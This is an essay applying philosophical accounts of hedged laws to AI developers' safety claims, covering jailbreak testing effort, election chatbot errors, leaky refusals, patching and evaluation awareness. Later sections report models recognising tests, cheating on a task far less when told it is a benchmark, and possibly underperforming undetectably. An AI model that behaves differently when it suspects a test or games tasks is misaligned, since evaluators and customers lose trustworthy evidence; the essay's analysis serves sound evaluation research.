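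Suppose M's developer responds to successive failures by excluding long conversations, then pasted documents, then requests in verse. Each exclusion may be accurate, and Glymour's learner also keeps revising what counts as normal. But if no exclusion has ever helped anyone predict a new failure, the proviso is only a list of past failures, and the developer has been wrong each time it implied that the list was complete. The developer can show that its case is different by writing down, before it adds an exclusion, how often it expects M to fail inside and outside the excluded conditions.

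Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit, so a scientist could always say that a degenerating series was about to recover. Customers can set their own limit. For example, a customer might decide to stop relying on the claim after two consecutive exclusions whose predictions fail.

### Exceptions in ordinary use

M's customers want to use the claim that M refuses dangerous requests to predict that it will refuse them. If M often doesn't, an explanation of why is little help to them. The claim therefore differs from "birds fly", which can still be true when a whole island of birds don't fly because their wings were clipped. Lange lets scientists ignore rare factors because a hedged law only has to be reliable enough for its purposes. By the same standard, frequent exceptions should count against the claim about M.

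Whether M's exceptions are frequent depends on the customer. In the original test M failed on 0.084% of dangerous requests in short chats and 2.4% in long conversations. If a share s of a customer's dangerous requests arrives in long conversations, the overall failure rate is

0.024s + 0.00084(1 − s)

A customer that accepts a rate of 0.5% will be satisfied as long as s is below about 18%. With the same test results, M may therefore be reliable enough for a hospital's appointments desk but much too unreliable for a companionship app. If the developer made the claim only for short customer-service chats, failures in the companionship app wouldn't refute it, because the app's owner would have applied it outside its intended use. The developer has to state that use so that others can tell whether a failure refutes the claim or someone has misapplied it.

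### Patches

Developers often respond to a failure by changing the model, its instructions or its safeguards, while keeping the wording of the claim. The claim that the old version refuses dangerous requests is still refuted. If Jones trains for a year and then runs a mile in four minutes, he hasn't shown that he could do it last year. The same words make a new claim when applied to the new version, and the old test results don't show whether that claim is true.

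A patch is an honest revision if the developer admits that the old version failed, says when it made the change, and tests the new version on requests it didn't use to make the patch. The developer should also repeat the earlier tests, because fixing one fault can cause another. OpenAI met part of this standard when it gave SecureBio an updated GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, an outside group, had found the fault, and it tested the new variant itself. But if SecureBio reused its earlier requests, a variant that had only learned to refuse those requests would also have passed.

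Patching becomes evasion when it prevents failures from counting against the claim. M's developer could train M on the 12 long conversations in which it failed, rerun the same 12 and announce that M now refuses in long conversations. Or the developer could patch M without telling anyone, so that a journalist who had seen a failure could no longer reproduce it. A developer could also make the same claim about each new version and dismiss every failure as belonging to an earlier one.

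Customers can guard against that last tactic by keeping a record of the developer's claims as well as the model's behaviour. In early 2024, election officials and AI researchers asked five language models basic questions about voting, such as where to find the nearest polling place (Fortune, 2024). All five, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, failed to varying degrees. These results can't refute a claim about the 2026 versions, but they are a reason to want evidence when a company says its latest version handles such questions well.

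### Seven chatbots before an election

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) makes a claim of this sort that outsiders could test. The company gave two models more than 600 prompts each about the US midterm elections, and the models searched the web for 92% and 95% of them. It concluded that users asking about the midterms "are consistently routed to up-to-date information". That conclusion is stronger than the figures support, because a model can search the web and still give a wrong answer.

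In October the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the 2 November story on the results by NPR, the US public radio network. Of the answers about the practicalities of voting, 13.9% were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. For one district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

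Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, replied that the testers had done part of their research through an API, which lets developers connect their own software to Claude. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit said it had separately compared Claude's responses through the API and on the web in an internal test, and had found them comparable.

Aciman's explanation is better than Jones's Sunday, because Anthropic had described the relevant safeguards six months before he gave it. Anthropic's April post mentions instructions that accompany every conversation on Claude.ai, and a banner there directing people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. It also explains that Claude can find recent information when web search is on. If the lack of web search caused the errors, answers on Claude.ai should have been clearly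 more accurate, but the nonprofit's comparison suggests that they weren't.

But that comparison is weak evidence. Bot Mutiny doesn't report how many answers the nonprofit compared or how similar they had to be to count as comparable. Comparing only the text of the answers would also have missed the banner, which the website displays and the API doesn't. Claude was also changing at the time. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026), the company expected to start a new service for questions about polling places and identification later in October, so a comparison early in the month might have had different results from one at the end.

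Aciman said only that some safeguards may have been inactive. On the reported evidence, his explanation has failed the only test anyone has described, and Anthropic could respond by publishing Claude.ai's error rate on the same questions. Even if he was right, his explanation would defend the claim only for people who use Claude.ai. Many people use Claude through other companies' products, which connect through the API.

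If the web answers were as bad, the April claim fails because the exceptions are common in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register. A user could get a wrong registration deadline just by asking an ordinary question.

NPR also ran its own test, this time of refusals. Its reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races, and all five declined at first. When the reporters asked again, saying that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative persona, though none did so for an independent one. The nonprofit's researchers call such answers "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told NPR that if there is a rule against recommending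 candidates, "it has to work every time". He was treating the rule as a strict generalisation, which one leaky refusal refutes.

OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That amounts to saying the exceptions lie outside ordinary use. But many voters are in a hurry, and OpenAI would need to show how often those voters get such lists.

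Aciman said Claude's two lists were framed as responses to the criteria in the prompts, which disputes whether they were recommendations. He also said Anthropic had recently updated Claude's default instructions on Claude.ai, which is a patch. Finally, he said people asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations during a week in September. That figure doesn't measure how often Claude complies when asked.

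Use can also change quickly, so a behaviour that hardly matters now may soon become important. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations in a sample were specifically about elections or voting, but on Election Day the share was more than 5%. People were also much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in less prominent contests, such as judicial races.

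### A fresh trial for model M

M's developer now amends its claim to "M refuses dangerous requests, except in long conversations." To test this claim, the developer sends M 9,500 new dangerous requests of the same kinds as before, all in short chats, with the same weights, instructions, safeguards and graders. The developer expects about 8 failures, as in the first trial, but M fails 40 times.

Luck is a very unlikely explanation. If M's failure rate were the same in both trials, each of the 48 failures would be equally likely to occur in either, and the chance of 40 or more occurring in the second would be about one in 600,000. This assumes that the failures are independent, so the developer should check that the 40 requests aren't near copies of a few originals. The developer should also have announced a limit before the trial. A limit of 22 failures would have been reasonable, because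 a gap as large as 8 against 22 arises by luck less than 1% of the time.

The new exclusion can't explain the 40 failures, since none of them happened in a long conversation. Long conversations may well interfere with M's refusals, as the developer believes. But the amended claim also implied that M would fail in short chats only by chance and about as rarely as before, and the fresh trial refutes that. M still refused 99.6% of the requests, which is fewer than the developer led customers to expect but may be good enough for some of them.

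Suppose the developer reruns the 40 requests and finds that M answers 31 of them nearly every time. In all 31, the user had pasted a very long document into the chat. The developer may now exclude long documents too, and should predict about nine failures in the next 9,500 short chats without them. If M fails about nine times, the repair is progressive in Lakatos's sense, and customers have learned something useful. If M fails another 40 times for a third reason, the developer has made two exclusions whose predictions failed, and a buyer with the limit suggested above would stop relying on the claim.

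The developer could instead retrain M to cope with long documents, which may well be better for its customers. The retrained model would be a new model and would need a new trial, and the 40 failures would still count against M.

### Who is able to refute the claim

Chatbots' answers to election questions are unusually easy for outsiders to check. Anyone can compare the registration deadline a chatbot gives with the official one, and *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) is an outside evaluation of how accurate such answers are. But only an expert can judge whether an answer about a pathogen gives dangerous help, and the expert may be unable to publish the request or the answer without spreading the danger.

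Limited access to data is another obstacle. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, which covers the 2024 German state elections, reports that outside research substantially improved Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. But barriers to data access greatly restricted the same researchers' work on other chatbots.

Even a tester who finds many failures may be unable to rule out the developer's excuse. Usually only the developer knows which safeguards were active, what earlier versions did and how often ordinary users meet the same problem. Anthropic's usage figures, for example, came from its own analysis of 250,000 conversations, which no outside tester could have done. Vishwarupe and colleagues' complaint about missing prompts and protocols therefore applies to developers' excuses as well as to their original claims.

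If a developer blames an interfering factor for its model's failures but won't let anyone else check, customers should treat the failures as unexplained. M's developer might have good reason not to publish the 31 chats with long documents, since some contain dangerous answers. But it could show them to an independent reviewer in confidence and let the reviewer choose the requests for the next trial.

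## Which conditions are normal for a model that people try to break?

A reviewer testing M could copy requests from ordinary users or hire people to get round M's refusals. M would probably fail far more often against the hired people. Several philosophers read "other things being equal" as "normally". On that reading, these failures count against the claim that M behaves safely, other things being equal, only if being attacked is a normal condition for M.

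Reading the hedge as "normally" avoids two problems with the accounts of Fodor and of Pietroski and Rey. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, those accounts don't require undisturbed cases to be common, so they would allow "Other things being equal, there are no clouds in the sky," because something explains every cloud. But "Normally there are no clouds in the sky" is false in most places. "Normally" also allows for chance. A caesium-137 atom normally decays within 60 years, although no added condition would make the decay certain. Similarly, M's eight chance failures in the first trial are compatible with the claim that M normally refuses.

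### Would an unsafe model have survived?

Schurz (2001), in *What is 'Normal'?*, calls statements of the form "if A, then normally B" normic laws. Some philosophers had held that what is normal for a thing doesn't depend on what most such things do. The function of a sperm cell, for example, is to fertilise an egg, though hardly any do. A developer could similarly say that refusing is M's function, however often M fails to refuse, but a hospital could learn nothing from this about how M will behave with tomorrow's patients. *Statistical and Non-Statistical Normality* (2013) argues that "normally", used as a description, must imply "in most cases".

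Schurz also thinks that normic laws imply a majority, and his reason is evolution. The encyclopedia gives his argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Living things have to keep themselves in certain states to stay alive, and they have mechanisms that compensate for disturbances. Products of cultural evolution, such as governments, regulate themselves too.
2. These mechanisms exist because they helped earlier systems to survive and reproduce.
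3. They are imperfect, so exceptions occur.
4. Systems that spent most of their time outside the necessary states would have died out.
5. So in most cases the systems that remain behave as the normic law says.

One of Schurz's examples is that turning the ignition key normally starts his car. Although cars don't reproduce, manufacturers copy the designs that work, and drivers stop buying the ones that don't. Training and product revision could have a similar effect on M, since training favours answers that score well and developers repair the faults they hear about. OpenAI credits new training techniques with making GPT-6 Astra more resistant to jailbreaks, and also mentions a programme of internal and external testing and repair.

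This selection is weaker than it is for cars, though. Drivers report cars that won't start, but someone who wanted instructions for a weapon and got them has no reason to report the failure. Researchers who find failures do want to report them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one.

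M could also answer many dangerous requests and still sell well, because most customers buy it for harmless work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, compared models' scores on a standard test of general ability with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, ability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The amount of work the developer had put into defences seemed to matter most. Customers who choose the most capable model therefore don't automatically select for refusals. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, selection may even favour unsafe versions, since people can cheaply remove the refusals and share the result.

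Even strong selection would make M reliable only in conditions like those it was selected in. Dodos, for example, did well without fear of people until sailors landed on Mauritius. M's developer has removed failures that people have already found, which is some reason to expect M to refuse in familiar situations but little reason to expect it to refuse under a new kind of attack.

Schurz's conclusion is also weak for this purpose, because "most" can mean anything over half. A model that refused 60% of dangerous requests would satisfy it.

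### What people expect

Spohn (2014), in *The epistemic account of ceteris paribus conditions*, doubts that normal conditions can be defined statistically for every hedged law. Hooke's law relates the stretch of a spring to the force on it, and holds for well-made springs that people handle with care. Nobody has counted how often springs are in such conditions, and it isn't clear which springs to count. Spohn thinks "usual" generally means usual for us.

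Spohn therefore explains normal conditions by what people expect. A condition is normal, roughly, if it is not unexpected. Someone who says "normally, Fs are Gs" expresses a conditional belief that an F will be G if nothing unexpected is the case. He thinks conditional beliefs in general are neither true nor false, so he stops looking for the circumstances that would make a hedged claim true.

His theory measures disbelief with whole numbers. A person's rank κ(A) is 0 if she doesn't disbelieve A, and is higher the more firmly she disbelieves it. Her rank for B given A is

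κ(B | A) = κ(A and B) − κ(A)

Suppose the manager of a hospital's appointments desk expects M to refuse the next dangerous request, and her rank for "M answers" is 2. She also knows that M might well answer a skilled attacker, so her rank for "M answers", given an attack, is 0. It follows that

κ(M answers) ≤ κ(attack and M answers) = κ(attack) + 0

Her rank for an attack must therefore be at least 2, which means she must disbelieve that the next request is an attack at least as firmly as she disbelieves that M will answer it.

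That may be reasonable at an appointments desk. But nobody should be surprised if skilled attackers sent some of the dangerous requests that a public chatbot received this month. Anyone who knows this, and knows that M might answer such attackers' requests, can't consistently expect M to refuse every dangerous request.

Spohn also allows for exceptions to exceptions. A penguin is an exceptional bird because it can't fly, and a penguin that could fly would be doubly exceptional. Similarly, an attack on M may be an exceptional condition, and an attack that the developer already knows how to block may be an exception to that exception.

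All this describes well how a sensible person reasons about M. It is less helpful for a published claim, because readers expect different conditions. M's own testers see attacks every day, while the appointments manager may never see one. Both could say "M normally refuses" with different conditions in mind, and neither could tell from the sentence which conditions the other meant.

### What the purpose allows people to ignore

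Lange allows scientists to ignore factors too rare or too weak to matter for a law's purpose. He quotes John Stuart Mill on the tides, which depend mainly on the sun and moon but also on the wind and the shape of the seabed. A family planning a day at the beach can ignore the wind, but the pilot of a loaded tanker crossing a sandbar should take it into account.

So whether M's developer can ignore attackers depends on what the claim is for. If a hospital only wants to know whether patients who mention an overdose will get a safe reply, people who spend hours trying to break M may not matter much. But developers also cite their safeguards to justify offering a model to the public, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.2. When a claim is meant to show that safeguards stop misuse, the developer can't ignore the people who attempt it, however few they are.

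The more harm one failure could do, the fewer failures a developer can ignore. If each failure does ten times as much harm, the failure rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way about Claude Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking than its predecessors, the company chose a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would block some harmless requests.

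Lange's account suits safety claims better than Schurz's or Spohn's, because under it the developer must say what the claim is for, and it isn't enough for the claim to hold in most cases. But the developer still needs some idea of how often each kind of interference will occur, which is hard to know for a model under attack.

### Interference that responds to the claim

Most interference in the natural sciences doesn't respond to what scientists publish, so they can use its past frequency as a guide. A comet, for example, doesn't change course because an astronomer has published a planet's orbit. Biology offers a closer parallel to attacks on models, because parasites evolve ways round their hosts' defences. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) likewise describes attackers and defenders of AI models as evolving together. Unlike parasites, however, people who attack models can read about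 the defences, decide whether an attack is worth the effort and publish instructions for others.

People who attack models can do all of this. They can learn what to try from a claim that M never helps with hacking, and more of them will think it worth trying as M becomes more useful to hackers. Some developers also invite attacks by paying outsiders to find failures.

Sharing an attack can quickly make a failure more common. Suppose one dangerous request in 100,000 has some odd feature that makes M answer. The developer could reasonably treat the feature as negligible. If somebody then describes it on a popular forum, one in 20 dangerous requests may have it within days, raising M's failure rate to about 5% with no change in M. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that parts of some successful attacks were already public.

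FAR.AI also thinks that when one model refuses an attacker, the attacker will probably try several others. If so, the number of attacks on M depends partly on how easy other models are to break, and may rise when one of them gets better safeguards.

So the developer can't settle what is normal for M by looking at last month's requests. Adding "unless somebody is trying to break it" wouldn't help either, because that is an indefinite proviso and would exclude the cases that matter most for preventing misuse.

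### How much effort a model withstood

Testers improve the proviso by stating how much effort an attack took. UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. It found one for every system it tested, but the effort required varied a great deal. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) adds a later case from the same team. FAR.AI instead estimated what it would cost an attacker using its tools to find an attack that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

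| Source | System and subject | Effort | Did the testers get through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A leading system, biological misuse | 10 minutes of expert time | Yes |
| UK AISI | A leading system released six months later, biological misuse | Over 7 hours of expert time | Yes |
| The Star | OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in spring 2026, hacking advice | About 6 hours | Yes |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Grok 4.5, every area tested | $58 | Yes |
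| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 | Yes |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,000, if an attack exists | No |

The rows aren't all comparable, because hours of expert time and dollars measure different things and the testers had different standards of success. Within each organisation's results, though, the differences are large. Testers succeeded in both of AISI's timed tests of biological misuse, but the effort required rose about fortyfold between them. A record of only whether anyone broke the system would have shown no improvement.

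A model's resistance to jailbreaks in one subject is weak evidence of its resistance in another. Davies, who leads the AISI team, puts the time needed to jailbreak a model at about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found systems that answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

The claim "M withstood seven hours of expert effort" has a definite or nearly definite proviso. The developer can specify who the experts were, which version of M they tested, what subject they asked about and what would have counted as success. The developer must also state what access the testers had. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the team unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and versions of the model without certain guardrails, and switched off some protections during testing. An outsider with none of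 this would probably have needed longer. Once the developer has stated these conditions, another team can repeat the test. If that team succeeds in three hours, it refutes the general claim that such experts need seven.

Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". Without knowing how many hours the testers spent and what access they had, a reader can't tell how extensive the search was. Such conditions can be stated briefly. The abstract of UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, says that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards and that the results therefore don't describe the models in public use.

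A definite proviso doesn't make the result a guarantee, and FAR.AI says of its own best results, "That is not a certificate of safety." One test is also weak evidence of how long the next team would need. Suppose an expert needs seven hours on average to break M, with the same chance of success in every hour. One expert has a 13% chance of succeeding in the first hour. If ten experts work separately for an hour each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. If novices are a hundred times slower, a thousand of them working for an hour each have the same chance, and the first to succeed can tell everyone else.

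A reviewer could give M both trials described at the start and keep the results separate. The requests copied from ordinary users would help a hospital judge what to expect from its patients, while the hours that the hired attackers needed would help show whether M is safe to offer to the public.

### When the test is the unusual condition

Both trials rely on M behaving in a test as it would in use. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and if this changes what they do, the test itself is an interfering factor. This problem does not arise with springs, which stretch in the same way whether or not a physicist is measuring them.

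Anthropic measured whether Claude Mythos 5.2 recognised that it was being tested during automated audits, in which software puts the model through many situations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), describes the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs the model recognised the test were connected to a particular choice it made.

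| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 may have recognised tests more often than this, because recognition that had no apparent effect on a choice scored lower. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found test recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. The similarity to Anthropic's 43% may be a coincidence, because the two groups used different tests.

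These figures show how often models recognise tests, but a customer also needs to know how that recognition changes the models' behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. The direction isn't obvious, since a model that recognises a test of its refusals may refuse more than usual, or may answer a would-be poisoner because the person is fictional and can't hurt anyone.

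A small experiment on cheating gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
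| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line had little effect on Fable 5.1 but a large effect on Fable 5.2. However, peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, and calls the result very tentative. Being told about a test is also different from noticing one. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs without the line, so its cheating rate when it suspects nothing could be higher than 34%.

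Purely as an illustration, suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time otherwise, and recognises 43% of tests. An evaluator would measure a rate of

0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 34% ≈ 22%

and the rate in real use would be about half as high again. If the next version recognised every test, the evaluator would measure 7%. The model would seem much safer, though its behaviour in use hadn't changed at all.

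Test recognition also weakens the argument from selection. If M can detect tests, a developer who keeps the versions that do best in them may be selecting for good behaviour in tests alone. In Spohn's sense of what is usual for us, tests are usual for an evaluator but very unusual for a customer.

The evidence so far doesn't show that most test results are wrong. UK AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found no case in which a model's written reasoning mentioned a plan to do so. In a few cases, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. AISI accepts that a model could underperform in ways its monitor can't detect, and the transcripts predate the models in the tables above.

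### Real conversations as tests

One reply is to make tests harder to recognise. M's developer could take real conversations from an earlier version, with users' permission, and have M write the next reply in each. The users in these conversations are real, so M couldn't recognise the test from an invented user. OpenAI did something related when it built new evaluations from unwanted behaviour it had seen in its long-running internal model.

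Collecting enough cases would be hard. If one real message in 10,000 is a dangerous request, the developer needs 95 million messages to find 9,500 dangerous ones. The developer would have to use software to find them, and the software would tend to miss the well-disguised ones. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people had already thought of. For agents, the developer also has to simulate websites, files and other people's replies, and any mistake in the simulation could reveal that it is a test.

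Another reply is that recognising a test doesn't matter if the model behaves the same whether or not it does so. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude for this consistency. M's developer could check by sending M the same requests with and without a statement that they are part of a test. A large difference in behaviour would be a clear warning. A small one would be less informative, because M might suspect a test in both conditions, and nobody can make M certain that it isn't being tested.

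Developers can also watch what a model does after release, when the requests are real. OpenAI blocks misuse as it happens, looks for it afterwards, and treats accounts it considers risky more cautiously. Monitoring can reveal a newly shared attack within days, which no test before release could do. It works less well for failures that resemble harmless use, because somebody has to notice them first. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning being readable, and Forkast reports that researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams have publicly expressed deep concern about a decline in readability with GPT-6 Astra. Developers of open models can't monitor or repair copies that run on other people's computers.

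Even perfect monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. If M gives a patient the wrong opening hours, the hospital can apologise and the developer can correct M. But once M has given somebody working instructions for a weapon, the developer can't take them back, even if it stops M from doing it again.

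## Is the claim really about a disposition or a mechanism?

Suppose M gives somebody working instructions for a weapon. Some philosophers would say that M may still have had a disposition to refuse, and that something kept it from showing. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way when triggered, and a thing can have one without showing it. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. If "M refuses dangerous requests" describes a disposition, the instructions M gave aren't an exception to it.

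John Stuart Mill took this view of laws in 1836, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Mill thought the real law is that heavy bodies *tend* to fall to the ground, so a rising balloon is only an apparent exception. Nancy Cartwright later added an argument from scientific practice. Scientists study a factor in isolation, then use what they learn to explain messier cases. Cartwright argues that this makes sense only if the factor has a fixed capacity that it keeps across situations.

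Hüttemann (2014), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws in Physics*, replaces "other things being equal, all As behave in way Σ" with "all As are disposed to behave in way Σ". The new sentence needs no hedge, because every A has the disposition whether or not it shows. Alexander Bird keeps the hedge for most laws, because he thinks only the fundamental dispositions of physics are more or less immune to interference. M's tendency to refuse isn't one of those, so on Bird's view the claim about M would still hold only other things being equal.

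An ordinary property, such as being round, is either present or absent. Lipton (1999) points out in *All Else Being Equal* that a disposition can also be present without being displayed. An evaluator who sees M answer a dangerous request therefore can't tell from the answer alone whether M lacks the disposition to refuse or has it but isn't displaying it.

### Finks, masks and mimics

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes three kinds of counterexample to the simple analysis of dispositions, which says that M is disposed to refuse dangerous requests if and only if it would refuse such a request if it received one.

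A fink adds or removes a disposition at the moment it is tested. For example, a safety device might detect that somebody is about to touch a live wire and make the wire dead just in time. The wire is live, but nobody who touches it gets a shock. For a model, the fink could be a customer's software that detects dangerous requests and, before M can reply, replaces M's weights with those of a version that the customer has trained not to refuse.

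A mask, or antidote, leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in packing material is still fragile, but it won't break when knocked. A jailbreak may mask M's tendency to refuse in the same way, since M's weights don't change and M refuses the same request once the jailbreak is removed.

A mimic produces the behaviour without the disposition. A polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but it will break when struck if someone nearby hates the squeak it makes and tears it up. Classifiers can similarly mimic a disposition to refuse. An early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused SecureBio's requests without classifiers, so someone who had used the model only with them could easily have credited it with a disposition to refuse that it largely lacked.

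Some defenders of the simple analysis, including the philosophers Choi and Gundersen, reply that the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break when struck without its wrapping, not the disposition to break when struck. On this view, a thing's surroundings help to determine its dispositions. David Lewis held that a thing's dispositions depend only on the thing itself, so exact duplicates share them all. If a model is just its weights, Lewis would give Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which differ only in their outer safeguards, the same disposition to refuse, while Choi and Gundersen could give them different ones. A developer who says that a model is disposed to refuse therefore has to say whether the safeguards are included.

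### Two tendencies at once

Mill wrote that there are "two laws, each possibly acting in the whole hundred cases", rather than one law that acts in ninety-nine cases and an exception in the hundredth. M's training has given it a tendency to do what users ask and a tendency to refuse, and a dangerous request triggers both. On Mill's view, when M answers such a request, the tendency to refuse is still acting but is outweighed by the tendency to do what users ask. When M refuses a harmless request, the tendency to refuse has wrongly outweighed the other. The opposite claim, that M answers dangerous requests, is also compatible with this view, because M can have both tendencies.

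This is a plausible description of M, but it is of little use to a hospital. Earman and Roberts object that a tendency may be present without being dominant, in which case what happens may not even roughly resemble what the tendency would produce by itself. A model that answered every dangerous request it received could still have a tendency to refuse. Cartwright accepts that a capacity by itself implies nothing about what will happen. On her view, as Earman and Roberts explain it, a magnet's capacity to attract steel doesn't let us infer that a nearby paper clip will move, since something else may hold it in place. She also thinks some of the factors at work in any real situation lie beyond all our theories. Earman and Roberts reply that laws about capacities would then be compatible with any course of events, so it is hard to see how anyone could use them to make predictions.

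Physicists can often predict what will happen because they have rules for combining tendencies. If a balloon weighs 10 newtons and the air pushes it up with a force of 12, the net force is 2 newtons upwards. Hüttemann's own example is the carbon monoxide molecule, which both rotates and vibrates. Physicists work out how each motion would behave alone, then use a law of quantum mechanics to combine the two into the energy levels of the whole molecule. He admits chemistry and biology probably have no laws of combination as strict as this, but thinks local rules of thumb would be enough.

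M's developer doesn't have even a rule of thumb. In the first trial, M's failure rate was 0.084% in short chats and 2.4% in long conversations. Suppose the developer now finds that asking M to play a character raises the rate in short chats to 1%. Nobody has tested role-play in long conversations. If the two increases simply add up, M will fail there about 3.3% of the time. But perhaps each factor multiplies the odds of an answer, where the odds are p/(1 − p) for a failure rate of p. Long conversations multiply the odds by about 29.2 and role-play by about 12, so together they give

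0.000843 × 29.2 × 12 ≈ 0.295

which is a failure rate of about 23%. Both rules fit everything the developer has measured so far. To choose between them, the developer has to test the combination, and by then it knows the failure rate without needing to mention tendencies. Only if the same rule goes on giving the right answer for other combinations will the talk of competing tendencies help anyone to predict something new.

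### What M does when nothing interferes

Lipton raises a second objection, against his own view. We explain "fragile" by saying that a fragile thing would break if dropped, other things being equal. The proviso has only moved from the law to the conditions that trigger the disposition. M is disposed to refuse a dangerous request when nothing interferes, but "nothing interferes" is as indefinite as before.

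Lipton answers that people can refer to a disposition without being able to list its triggering conditions, just as they could refer to gold before anyone knew its atomic number. Standard examples, some theory and the way the world is actually divided up together determine what the word refers to. He adds that this must work somehow, because almost every dispositional word has the same problem. He may well be right about meaning, but people who could refer to gold still mistook fool's gold for it. Similarly, a hospital that understands "disposed to refuse" may still be unable to tell whether M will refuse its patients.

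Hüttemann avoids the notion of interference by proposing that a disposition manifests completely when the system is isolated from all other factors. This is clear enough for a planet or a molecule, but a language model does nothing until it receives text, and every request has a particular language and wording. The nearest thing to isolation is a single request with no system prompt. But Claude Fable 5.1 failed far more often in that condition than with the claude.ai system prompt, so isolating this model made it less likely to refuse.

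His advice on testing is more useful. He compares Newton's first law, that a body keeps moving in a straight line unless forces act on it, with an invented rival law that every body rotates unless forces act on it. Nobody can remove every force, but physicists can weaken a magnetic field and see whether a charged particle's motion gets closer to a straight line or to rotation. M's developer could similarly delete earlier messages from the 12 long conversations in stages. Suppose M answers 65% of the time with all 80 messages in place, 20% of the time with 40 and 1% of the time with 10. M then refuses more often as the conversation gets shorter, which is evidence that it is disposed to refuse and that something in the earlier messages interferes, even if nobody can yet identify it.

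The developer must decide beforehand what belongs to M. Otherwise, someone could count post-training as interference and remove that instead, and M would come closer to answering. Hüttemann sets the same requirement when discussing Woodward's charged particles, because an undisturbed particle's acceleration depends on whether the electric field is part of the system.

### A mechanism that nobody has to understand

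Strevens keeps the hedge and explains it by a causal mechanism. When scientists make a causal generalisation, he argues, they usually have a particular mechanism in mind, even if they know nothing about how it works. Call this target mechanism T. On his account, "Other things being equal, in conditions Z, Fs are G" is true if and only if:

When conditions O hold, Z and F bring about G by way of T.

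O is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees that T has what it needs to operate, that nothing interferes with it, and that nothing undoes its effect. For M, F means that a request is dangerous, G means that M refuses it, and Z contains any conditions the developer states, such as that the classifiers are on. The claim covers only cases in which T runs unimpeded.

Nobody has to know what O contains. Strevens imagines scientists who find some grey ravens and conclude that ravens aren't all black by nature. Decades later they discover that an industrial pollutant had stopped the birds' feathers from darkening. He thinks they would then say that the grey ravens had never counted against the hypothesis, which was always about ravens' natural colouring. By the same reasoning, if M's developer discovers what blocks refusal in the 12 long conversations, those failures will never have counted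 against the claim. Strevens accepts that until such a discovery is made, the people testing a hypothesis may not know what it predicts about a given case, and M's customers wouldn't know what the claim about M predicts either.

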